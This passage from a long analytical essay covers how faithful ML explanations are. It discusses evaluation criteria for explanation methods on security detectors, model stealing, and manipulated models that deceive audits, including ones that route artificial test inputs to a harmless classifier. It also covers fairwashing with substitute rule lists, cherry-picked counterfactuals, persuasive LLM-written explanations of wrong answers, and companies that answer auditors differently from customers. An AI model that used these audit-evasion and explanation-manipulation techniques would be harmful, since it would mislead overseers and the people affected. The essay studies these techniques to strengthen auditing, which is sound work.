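| SHAP | 9.1 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Gradient | 0.0081 | 0.0000078 | 0.011 | 0.00076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.000054 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.0084 | 0.0000017 | 0.013 | 0.029 |

The paper's text states that both Integrated Gradients and LRP produce results "in less than 50 ms". LRP takes about 13 milliseconds on average (the 50 in the paper's summary is the sum of the four values, not their mean). But Integrated Gradients takes 300 milliseconds on average, and about 110 even on a graphics card. The mistake matters little in practice, because 300 milliseconds won't delay an analyst, whereas LEMNA's eleven and a half minutes on DAMD will.

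LIME averages 0.21 seconds, less than Integrated Gradients. However, the times for the black-box methods exclude creating the altered copies and running the model on them, so the table understates LIME's run time.

### The recommendation and the stolen model

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP for security systems in general, and LIME for users without access to the model's weights. Their conclusion that white-box methods rank higher on every criterion overstates their results. On average, LIME was slightly more accurate than the plain gradient (0.582 against 0.600, where lower is better), and no method did better than another on robustness.

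Users without access to a model's internals can also train a substitute, which is called model stealing. They query the model many times, train their own network on its outputs, and apply a white-box method to that network. Warnecke and colleagues tested this on Drebin+ and Mimicus+, whose networks both have two hidden layers. They trained substitutes with one, two and three layers and compared the LRP maps.

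The substitutes shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original model on Drebin+ and about 55% on Mimicus+. The paper describes this as better than what black-box methods achieve. However, the comparison favours the substitutes because the standard was an LRP map and the substitutes also used LRP.

On Drebin+, the substitutes agreed with one another (about 85%) more than with the original. A user who trains several substitutes and finds that their maps match might therefore trust the result too much. Rawal's group saw the opposite problem with the Amazon rankings, where substitutes of similar accuracy relied on very different features.

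### Why no method passed on robustness

Warnecke and colleagues judged robustness from the literature, without attacking the explanation methods, and gave all six the lowest rating. Published attacks covered the white-box methods as well as LIME and SHAP. Nobody had attacked LEMNA, but it relies on the same kind of artificial queries as LIME, so they expected it to have the same weakness.

The six methods have identical ratings but may not be equally easy to manipulate, because the attacks require different kinds of control. An attacker normally needs the model's weights to alter an input so that it falsifies a gradient map, but deceiving LIME requires control over how the model answers the artificial queries. Warnecke and colleagues say this makes robustness difficult to assess.

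They also doubted that the known attacks would work on security data without changes. The attack by Dombrowski's group adjusts each pixel by a tiny amount in the direction that improves the map. But an Android app either requests permission to send text messages or does not, so that feature is 1 or 0 and cannot change by less than a whole unit. An attacker who searches over fractional values and then rounds the result may lose the effect or change the prediction. Bytecode and source code are even harder to alter, because replacing one instruction can break the program.

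These obstacles make the search harder but don't rule it out. In one respect the attacker has more freedom than with photographs, because the change can be visible as long as the program still works. An app can contain any number of unused web addresses, so an attacker could add them one at a time and keep those that move the map in the right direction. The DREBIN backdoor used such addresses as its trigger, although the attacker had also trained the model. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) studies the problem for graphs, which are also discrete inputs because two nodes are either connected or not.

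### What the criteria can miss

Descriptive accuracy is measured by deleting features, which can produce inputs unlike anything the network has seen. For VulDeePecker, Warnecke and colleagues replaced the top tokens with zeros, which leaves fragments that no programmer would write. The network's score may then drop because the snippet is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted tokens mattered. Anani's group saw this effect in their work on certified maps, where deleting an uninformative grid of pixels also sharply lowered the model's confidence.

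Stability is even easier to satisfy. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP perform a fixed sequence of calculations, so two runs on the same input always match and the methods score a perfect 1.000 by definition. LIME would get the same score if its user fixed the random seed, even though its map would still depend on the arbitrary choice of seed.

The definition also doesn't cover how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. In *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) measured this with max-sensitivity, where lower is better. The plain gradient had the worst value of eight methods, 0.726, compared with 0.249 for LIME and 0.183 for Integrated Gradients. Gradient explanations can therefore be perfectly stable in Warnecke's sense and still change more than LIME's between similar inputs.

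A manipulated model can also do well on the criteria. The bank's model, for example, decides almost entirely by gender, and the bank hid this by adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The table shows the results of gradient × input for a man with the highest income.

| | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Map (gender, income, taxes) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 400.1, −400) |
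| Chance of approval | 73% | 73% |
| Most relevant feature | Gender | Income |
| Chance of approval after deleting that feature | 52% | 0% |
| Area under the sparsity curve | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The misleading map has by far the better descriptive accuracy. Deleting the income creates an impossible record, an applicant who earns nothing but pays taxes on the highest income. The manipulated model's output changes sharply on this record, and under the test that change counts as proof that income mattered. Completeness, stability and efficiency are the same for both models, because the auditor runs the same calculation on each. The misleading map is worse only in sparsity, and a supplier whose model has hundreds of features could choose a target map that concentrates the relevance on a few of them.

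The deletion test would probably also fail to expose the models that Slack's group built, which send any input that looks artificial to a harmless classifier. A record with deleted features looks artificial, so the harmless classifier would also process the test records, and its outputs would confirm the false explanation.

The remaining criterion, robustness, is the only one that mentions an adversary. Its definition covers adversarial perturbations, meaning changes to the input, so someone who applied it literally would not check whether the model had been manipulated. Warnecke and colleagues interpret it more broadly, since they count the attack by Slack's group as evidence against LIME and SHAP.

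### Faults the explanations exposed

When nobody has tampered with the model, explanations can reveal what it has learned. Warnecke and colleagues read the maps as an analyst would and found artefacts, their term for features that influenced the predictions but had nothing to do with security.

The PDF detector relied mainly on JavaScript, which makes some sense because attackers often use it in malicious PDF files. It appeared in 88% of the malicious files in the dataset and only 6% of the harmless ones. But an attacker might evade such a detector by hiding the JavaScript or doing without it. Other important features were harder to justify, such as the number of boxes in US letter size. The detector's 99.4% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a different collection of files.

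Drebin+ treated an app as harmless if it used the touchscreen, appeared in the launcher and had internet access, although these features are common in both harmless and malicious apps. Its evidence for malware was better because it gave high scores to the permission to send text messages. This fits the FakeInstaller family, which is known for secretly texting premium numbers.

Explanations for VulDeePecker often highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs. VulDeePecker cuts every snippet to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders. In the buffer example, the network receives INT0 and INT1 instead of 50 and 100, so it cannot detect that the data are too long for the buffer. An analyst who sees these tokens highlighted might conclude that the network compared the two sizes, which would be plausible but wrong.

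The results for DAMD were more encouraging. In all the GoldDream apps, Integrated Gradients and LRP highlighted the same sequence of instructions, part of a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls. The paper claims there are artefacts in all four systems, but its discussion of DAMD describes none.

The problem also appeared beyond these datasets. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) studied newer vulnerability detectors based on transformers. These detectors perform well only when the training and test code come from the same software project. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that happen to accompany flaws without causing them.

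### Whether the ranking held

Later studies only partly support the recommendation of Integrated Gradients and LRP. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) adapted the criteria to networks that process code as a graph. The nodes are pieces of code, and the edges show syntax, execution order or data flow. Warnecke and Rieck, two of the original researchers, also took part. The study compared nine general methods and three graph-specific methods on the vulnerability detectors Devign, ReVeal and BGNN4VD.

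Each cell lists the results for these detectors in that order. Accuracy here measures how far the detector's performance drops after deletion, so higher is better in every column. Structural robustness is the share of the top nodes that stay the same after edges are randomly removed.

| Method | Descriptive accuracy | Sparsity | Structural robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.31, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.19, 0.14 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 |
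| LRP | 0.09, 0.10, 0.25 | 0.77, 0.14, 0.75 | 0.16, 0.71, 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.08, 0.18, 0.19 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.51 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.08 |

LRP was barely more accurate than random scores on Devign and less accurate than random scores on ReVeal. Integrated Gradients did well on Devign but also fell below random scores on ReVeal. Integrated Gradients had been the sparsest method in 2019 and was now among the densest. Ganz and colleagues found no clear winner. The Devign results deserve little weight because their version of this detector was right only 56% of the time, which left little to explain.

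Integrated Gradients scored best on structural robustness, but this test uses random damage, which is weaker than a deliberate attack. A method can also score well by always highlighting the same uninformative nodes. On ReVeal, eight of the twelve methods had an identical robustness of 0.71. Seven of these also had a contrastivity of 0.00, so they highlighted the same types of node in flawed and sound code. Ganz and colleagues observed that methods with low contrastivity gave most of the relevance to the root of the syntax tree, which every program has. Removing the root nodes lowered ReVeal's accuracy by only 5%.

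Bhusal and colleagues found more support for the 2019 ranking. They tested explanations for system logs, PDF malware and manipulated images, and measured faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's score and the drop in the prediction when that feature changes. Integrated Gradients had the highest value, 0.777, while LIME had 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. Their table only partly supports their conclusion that gradient-based methods consistently did better than methods that alter the input, because the plain gradient had the lowest faithfulness, 0.105, and Occlusion, which replaces features one at a time, reached 0.676.

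Another of their measures, a test that replaces the model's weights with random numbers, is difficult to interpret. Integrated Gradients scores a nearly perfect 0.994, but Bhusal and colleagues describe this value as the correlation between the maps before and after the replacement. If that is right, the maps hardly depended on the weights, which Adebayo's group would have counted as a failure.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, report poor effectiveness, stability and robustness for the methods they tested. They call an explanation stable if it survives slight changes to the model's parameters, and methods that alter the input did better by this definition. The stability ranking therefore reverses when the definition changes.

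### Asking experts, and asking the program

Bhusal and colleagues also showed explanations to four security experts. A log specialist was surprised that half the methods gave the highest relevance to an event they considered unimportant. A malware specialist would accept only the methods that ranked the average position of images in the PDF file as the top feature. All four thought that current methods could not give meaningful explanations for real tasks.

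These interviews are useful evidence of whether analysts would adopt the methods, but poor evidence of faithfulness, because the malware specialist would have rejected a correct explanation of a model that had learned something else. Such studies are also rare. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that only 14% of the relevant work had tested explanations on users.

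Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023), in *Hunting for Truth*, replaced the expert with a test on the program itself. They used a directed fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash and steers execution towards chosen lines. They directed it at the ten lines that an explanation rated highest and counted the crashes it found. They also measured how many of the lines the program executed before a crash, and how close those lines were to the crash.

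They tested four explanation methods on the detectors Devign and ReVeal, using old versions of three open-source programs with known flaws. GNNExplainer, a method for graph networks, did best overall. On average, 15.5% of the lines it selected were executed on the way to a crash, compared with 11.1% for SmoothGrad and 8.2% for lines chosen at random. GNNExplainer therefore did less than twice as well as random selection, though this was a demanding baseline because the random lines came from functions known to contain flaws.

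One flaw in Libxml2, a library for reading XML files, shows how this test and descriptive accuracy can give different results. The library miscalculates the length of a text, reserves too little memory and crashes when it copies the text. SmoothGrad highlighted two lines in the function that counts the length, one of which was irrelevant. When Ganz and colleagues removed these lines, ReVeal no longer reported a flaw, so SmoothGrad had good descriptive accuracy. GNNExplainer highlighted the line that reserves the memory, close to the crash. Removing that line did not change ReVeal's prediction, so GNNExplainer had worse descriptive accuracy even though its explanation was more useful.

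Ganz and colleagues object that descriptive accuracy evaluates an explanation using the same model that is being explained. They give the example of a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them. Deleting the water changes the prediction, so an explanation that highlights water scores well even though water isn't part of a boat.

The objection is sound if the analyst wants to find the flaw in the program. But someone who wants to know how the classifier works needs to know about the water, so a map that shows it should score well on descriptive accuracy. A map that scores well on descriptive accuracy but badly in the fuzzing test may be a faithful account of a bad detector, which would be a useful warning for a developer.

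Ganz and colleagues present their results as contradicting earlier advice on choosing explanation methods, but they did not test Integrated Gradients or LRP, the two methods recommended in 2019. Fuzzing also finds only flaws that make a program crash within the available time, and it has no obvious equivalent for malware, where there is no crash to look for.

Other researchers have started to check explanations against the location of the flaw. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines how well explanations of vulnerability detectors locate the flaw. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) introduces Detection Alignment, which measures the agreement between the lines that most influence a prediction and the lines that contain the flaw. Across several detectors and datasets, lines without any flaw consistently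 biased the predictions. A better explanation method cannot correct this, because a faithful explanation of such a detector has to highlight those lines.

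## Whether an explanation from the audited party is evidence

When Warnecke and colleagues compared explanation methods, they chose the methods themselves and gained nothing from a particular answer. In a dispute, the explanation usually comes from the party under suspicion. Suppose an applicant who suspects discrimination asks the lender for an explanation and receives a map in which existing loans account for the refusal and the postcode has no relevance. A sceptic can argue that this map is worthless as evidence:

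1. The lender chooses both the model and the explanation method.
2. Many explanations fit the same predictions.
3. The applicant cannot tell which of them are faithful.
4. A discriminating lender can therefore produce a favourable map as easily as a fair lender can, so the map does not favour innocence over guilt.

The conclusion depends on how often each kind of lender produces a favourable map:

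odds of fairness afterwards = odds beforehand × P(favourable map | fair lender) / P(favourable map | discriminating lender)

If both kinds of lender always produce a favourable map, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. They change little if lenders occasionally fail. For example, if fair lenders produce a favourable map 99% of the time and discriminating lenders 90% of the time, seeing one should raise a 50% belief that the lender is fair to only 52%. But a favourable map is stronger evidence of fairness when it is harder for a discriminating lender to produce one.

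### Gaining by choice alone

Retraining a model to falsify its maps takes work, and someone might find the code. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a supplier does not need to retrain the model. Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions about people, such as loan refusals.

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when developers look for faults in their own model or a company builds a skin cancer system with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to give one that nobody can challenge. They observe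 that many technical papers assume cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about adversarial cases.

Human experts who explain their decisions over many years lose people's trust if their explanations turn out to be wrong. A bank does not face this risk from an applicant who gets a single explanation and cannot test it.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated model generally has no unique "true internal reason" for a decision. Explanation methods measure different but sensible things, and no mathematical fact makes one of them correct. They compare the problem to sorting data into groups, where it makes little sense to ask which of two groupings is "more correct".

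Their experiments used standard software, with no attempt to optimise an attack. One of the programs, DiCE, generates counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different decision.

| What the supplier chooses | Data and models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | US income data, one model | For the same person, SHAP gave a high score to age, while DiCE gave the highest to capital gains |
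| Counterfactual | German Credit, one model | More than 100 different counterfactuals for each person |
| Model | Diabetes data, linear regression and a random forest | The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP maps differed for a patient with the same prediction |
| Model | German Credit, boosted trees and logistic regression | Fewer than half of one person's counterfactuals for the trees also worked for the regression |
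| Reference data for SHAP | Artificial data with two groups | Almost all the relevance moved from one feature to the other |

The choice of reference data could help the lender from the earlier examples. The lender's score is 2 × income − loans − 4 × flag. For a linear model, the version of SHAP in the last experiment multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its average in the reference data. The refused applicant has an income of 4, three loans and a flagged postcode. Suppose applicants from flagged postcodes have the same average income and average number of loans as everyone else.

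| Reference group | Average applicant in the group | Income | Loans | Postcode flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Income 3, one loan, no flag | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Applicants from flagged postcodes | Income 3, one loan, flag | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Both maps are correct. The lender could defend the second as comparing like with like, although it leaves existing loans as the only feature that counts against the applicant. The model, the method and every number are genuine, so an investigator would find no tampering.

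However, the experiments do not quite establish what the sceptic needs. They show that explanations vary widely, but a supplier that discriminates has to find a reasonable explanation that hides the discrimination, and Bordt and colleagues did not measure how often one exists. For feature attributions they mostly show plots for individual people, although the extra plots cover the first people in the test set rather than a hand-picked selection.

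### How free is the supplier's choice?

A regulator could weaken the argument by fixing the explanation method and the reference data in advance. The lender in the example would then have to compare the applicant with all applicants, and the postcode would reappear in the explanation. But the lender would still choose the model, and an examiner who could reject an absurd explanation method would struggle to object to a random forest that is as accurate as the alternative. The theorem by Anders and colleagues suggests that this choice gives a supplier considerable control over explanations, since the supplier can change a model's gradient maps without changing its predictions on real data.

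Another objection is that explanations seem ambiguous only because they answer different questions. "Would the lender have approved me without the postcode flag?" has exactly one answer, which is yes, because the score would have been 5 and the threshold is 2. The map with a zero for the postcode doesn't contradict this, because it answers a question about how the applicant differs from others in flagged postcodes. On this view, every precise question has a true explanation, and the supplier's advantage is that it chooses the question.

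This objection is right about the model, but it does not help someone who receives a single letter, because the lender has already chosen which question the letter answers. Someone who can query the model directly no longer needs the letter. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise an examiner with such access to ignore the supplier's explanations and test the model's decisions.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, goes further and claims that explanations computed after the fact are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reasons fairly. It cites Anders and colleagues for a proof that no such method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. This overstates their theorem, which covers certain gradient-based methods. Their paper also shows that projecting the explanation map onto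 the data manifold exposes the manipulation if the auditor knows the manifold well enough.

### A substitute model that looks fair

A supplier can also leave the unfair model unchanged and explain its decisions with a different one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this with an algorithm called LaundryML. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

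The substitute is a rule list, a short series of if-then rules that a person can read. The first rule that fits an applicant decides the outcome, and a default covers everyone else. To pass as an explanation, the list has to imitate the real model. Its fidelity is the share of people for whom the two make the same decision. Its unfairness is the difference between two groups' approval rates:

unfairness = |P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 2)|

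LaundryML looks for lists that minimise

(1 − β) × share of disagreements + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

The supplier sets β according to how fair the list should look and λ according to how short it should be. After finding the best list, the algorithm bars one of that list's conditions and searches again. It repeats this to produce a collection of lists, and the supplier picks the most convenient one.

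Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, so its unfairness is 0.20. A substitute rule list refuses 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the refused women. It approves half of each group, so its unfairness is zero, yet it agrees with the model in 90% of cases. The algorithm selects the list with the lower score. If an exact copy of the model has the same number of rules as the substitute, then with β = 0.5 the copy scores 0.10 and the substitute 0.05, so the algorithm selects the substitute. With β = 0.2 the scores are 0.04 and 0.08, and it selects the copy.

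Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income data, looking at gender, and on recidivism data from Florida, looking at race. They report that the lists had high fidelity and were considerably less unfair than the models they imitated.

High fidelity limits how much a substitute can hide. If two groups are of equal size and the substitute disagrees with the model in a share d of cases, it can change the gap in approval rates by at most 2d, which is two percentage points at 99% fidelity. But an auditor needs the real model's decisions to measure fidelity, and can calculate the gap directly from those decisions and each person's group.

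*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposed test that compares the substitute's fidelity between groups. In the example, fidelity is 90% for both men and women, so a simple comparison would reveal no problem.

The applicants themselves have a better chance of detecting the deception, because the lender refused fifty women who qualified under its published rules, and any one of them could notice. A second version of LaundryML prevents this by making a separate rule list for each person. Each list needs to match the real model's decision only for that person, so a refused woman would always receive rules under which she is refused. She could detect the deception only by comparing her rules with other people's.

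### Picking the convenient counterfactual

Hinns and colleagues examine a supplier who withholds explanations but doesn't invent any. In their example, a lender tells a woman it turned down that it would have approved her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the lender doesn't tell her that it would also have approved her if she had been a man.

Their definition of cherry-picking uses the models the supplier considered, the explanation methods it ran on them, and a criterion for ranking the results, such as changing as few features as possible. The supplier has cherry-picked if it hands over an explanation that is not the best by that criterion. In the example, the lender had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes. It broke that rule by giving advice with two changes when it could have given the explanation with one, changing gender.

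A cleverer supplier looks at the candidates first and announces the criterion afterwards. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. Two of her counterfactuals are:

| Change that would lead to approval | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

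The explanation that mentions gender is better when judged by the number of changes, but the other is slightly better when judged by distance. Both criteria are common, so a lender that claims to have used distance all along looks honest. The researchers call this "omittance".

They then tested whether an auditor could detect such a supplier on the Adult data. The supplier used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each person, and secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor received the code and random seeds, so it could regenerate all ten. When the supplier claimed to minimise distance, the auditor found that some reported explanations were not the best available. When the supplier claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found no discrepancies among the first 10 people and 8 among the first 100.

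Despite those results, a large audit would probably detect the deception, provided that the supplier has disclosed every candidate. If 8% of cases reveal the deception and they occur at random, an auditor who checks 10 cases has a 43% chance of missing them all, while one who checks 100 has about a 0.02% chance.

A ban on sensitive features is much harder to detect without the seeds. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with many different seeds, with and without the ban, and averaged the number of changes over 500 people. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the explanations had fewer changes with the ban, even though it removes options and would be expected to make explanations worse. DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, so luck can outweigh the effect of the ban.

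The comparison used average quality scores, but an auditor could simply check how often sex appears in the explanations. If it never appears in 500 explanations, although the method is free to change it, that is suspicious. The supplier could reasonably reply that nobody can act on advice to change sex, and many systems do leave such features out for that reason.

People who see only their own explanations can sometimes expose a contradiction by pooling them. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear model, but tells refused women they should have earned more and refused men they should have earned less. No linear model of income and gender can favor higher income for women and lower income for men, so either the lender's description of its model or some of its explanations must be false.

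In general, an auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better counterfactual but must check every candidate to rule it out. Even an auditor who reproduces the stated procedure perfectly cannot know whether the supplier first tried other seeds or methods and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend preventing cherry-picking by having regulators set standards for each field and requiring suppliers to use seeds and criteria announced in advance.

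### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can write an explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people notice.

The researchers took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, and had the language model Llama 3.3 write an explanation of two to five sentences for a given answer. The instructions varied the kind of reasoning, evidence (such as citations or equations), tone and layout. Other language models checked whether each explanation followed its instructions and rated how trustworthy it seemed, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones.

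Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions in random order, each with an answer and an explanation. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had misleading ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. In about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong, they said they had relied on the explanation.

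| Cases | Trust, wrong answer | Trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

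Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the difference is not statistically significant. But that row leaves out people who recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge. Over all cases, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. The results for medicine and business are more worrying, because participants trusted wrong answers more. They also trusted wrong answers more on hard questions, by 0.20 points.

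The experiment can't show how much trust in the wrong answers came from the explanations. It compared persuasive styles with plainer ones, but every wrong answer came with an explanation arguing for it. Participants might have trusted a wrong answer to a hard medical question just as much without any explanation. They were also not professionals, and they rated their trust without having to act on it.

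The study nevertheless supports the claim that recipients can't tell which explanations are faithful, at least on subjects they don't know. Refused loan applicants are usually in that position, since few people know how a lender's model works. The texts that most increased trust tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, which is also how a bank would normally write.

### What EU law requires

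*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which carried out the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her indicated very good credit, which seemed to contradict the actual assessment that she was not creditworthy.

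A court in Vienna asked whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to enough information to check that an explanation is accurate. Otherwise, the court pointed out, any company could give false information and the right would be useless. An expert appointed by the court had suggested checking the explanation by having the firm disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's.

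In its February 2025 ruling, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company that describes a different procedure therefore breaks the law. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The CJEU said that people can check whether their personal data are correct, but it did not say that they must be able to verify the explanation. An applicant can confirm that the lender recorded three loans, but not that the loans were the reason it refused the application.

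According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Challenging a decision effectively is hard if the stated reason may not be the real one. The ruling also suggests that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, which leaves room for the selective disclosure that Hinns and colleagues studied.

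A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it to disclose to the applicant. The authority or court may therefore see more of the real procedure than the applicant does. The ruling gives them this role so that they can weigh the competing interests, and does not expressly require them to test whether the explanation is true.

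The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The CJEU interpreted this broadly in a 2023 ruling, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can also apply when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions that rely on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for assessing creditworthiness, and that seriously affect a person. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and its practical effect depends on when the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Like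 the GDPR, it does not require that the recipient be able to verify the explanation.

### When an explanation does count

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to adversarial settings. A developer who wants to find faults has no reason to choose explanations that make the model look good, and can run several methods on the same model. The range of possible counterfactuals, which a dishonest supplier can exploit, helps this developer because each one may point to a different fault. The developer can also test a suspicion by changing the data or retraining the model, so a misleading map wastes time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion. Warnecke and colleagues, for example, used explanations to find artefacts in security systems.

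Even in a dispute, an explanation that counts against its supplier deserves more weight than one in its favour. If every map that is not favourable shows the postcode as decisive, the figures from the start of this section imply that a fair lender produces such a map 1% of the time, by mistake, and a discriminating lender 10% of the time, because it failed to hide the problem. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the lender discriminates should raise that estimate to 91% after seeing such a map, whereas the favourable map changed it by only two points.

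An incriminating explanation is also easier to check. If a lender's letter implies that it would have approved the applicant had she been a man, anyone with query access to the model can confirm this with one query, whereas confirming that gender never matters would take a great many queries.

An explanation map that suggests bias is stronger evidence if the method rarely produces such maps for fair models. If fair lenders also got one 10% of the time, it would not prove that a lender was biased. Methods whose results vary between runs could easily produce false signs of bias, and methods that divide relevance among related features can give ethnic origin a high score when the model uses only postcode. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an attacker can also alter an input to make a fair model look biased.

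A favourable map is stronger evidence when the supplier has less freedom. Suppose that rules fixed in advance reduce a discriminating lender's chance of producing a favourable map from 90% to 30%, while a fair lender's chance remains 99%. A favourable map would then raise the probability that the lender is fair from 50% to 77%. These percentages are illustrative. None of the experiments by Bordt, Aïvodji or Hinns and their colleagues measured how often real suppliers successfully hide discrimination, and a court or regulator would need some estimate of this to decide how much weight to give a favourable explanation.

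## What an auditor can check with more access

A lender that discriminates has a harder time producing a favourable explanation when auditors can see more of its system. The table lists four levels of access, and each normally includes those above it.

| Access | What the auditor can find | What a company can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Unequal approval rates, and explanations that contradict the model's decisions | Special answers for the auditor, or a change after the audit |
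| Explanations on request | A substitute model that makes different errors for different groups | A distortion small enough to escape the test |
| The model's weights | Maps from a different model, and wrongly computed maps | Training that makes a correctly computed map misleading |
| Training data and process | A penalty on the explanation in the training loss | Training records invented for the purpose |

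Most studies of this problem measure discrimination by the gap between two groups' approval rates, also known as demographic parity.

### Answers to queries

An auditor who can submit applications and read the decisions can measure the gap without relying on any explanation, unless the company recognises the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) points out that regulators currently have to announce their audits. A company can then use one model to answer the auditor and another to answer its customers.

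To catch this, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor must keep this idea secret. If the company knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible, and at least one of them is fair, it can submit that one, so basing the idea on a public dataset gives no protection.

They propose that the auditor privately collect records labeled with the correct answers, and flag the company if its answers differ from the labels too often. A company that doesn't know the labels does best to close the gap by changing as few of its real answers as possible. The model in the earlier fairwashing example approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, so the company has to change 100 of its 1,000 answers. Suppose the model's real answers disagree with the auditor's labels in 15% of cases. If all the changed answers had been correct,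 the disagreement rises to 25%, which the auditor would probably notice. If half of them had been wrong, it stays at 15%.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues derive the chance of detection geometrically. A set of n answers is a point in a space with n dimensions. The plausible answers form a ball of radius τ around the auditor's labels, and the fair answers form a flat surface at distance δ from the centre. The company moves from its real answers to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor detects this if the point lies outside the ball. If the real answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, the probability of detection is

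1 − (1/Wₙ) · ( ∫₀^arccos(δ/τ) sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) )

where Wₙ is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to π/2. The paper prints a minus sign where this formula has its second plus. With n = 2 and δ = τ/2, the printed version gives a "probability" of 1.16, whereas the geometry gives 0.06. The paper's lower bound on the detection rate has the same error.

When δ is a tenth of τ, the corrected formula gives a detection rate of about 20% for 100 queries and 98% for 1,000. If the auditor's own labels show no gap, δ is zero and the auditor never detects anything, because closing the gap can only bring the company's answers closer to the labels.

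The assumption about the real answers favours the auditor. Almost all of a 1,000-dimensional ball's volume lies just inside its surface, so the theorem in effect assumes that an honest company's answers are barely plausible.

The experiments were less encouraging. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used US census data to predict who has a job and compared racial groups. They also used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as smiling and compared men with women. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was often the whole gap. The researchers then set the auditor's threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, and raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For smiling, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero. In the other three tests, companies could still hide some of the gap. Good models make few errors when predicting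 smiling, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. Harder tasks, which probably include lending, need a looser one.

### A model that changes after the audit

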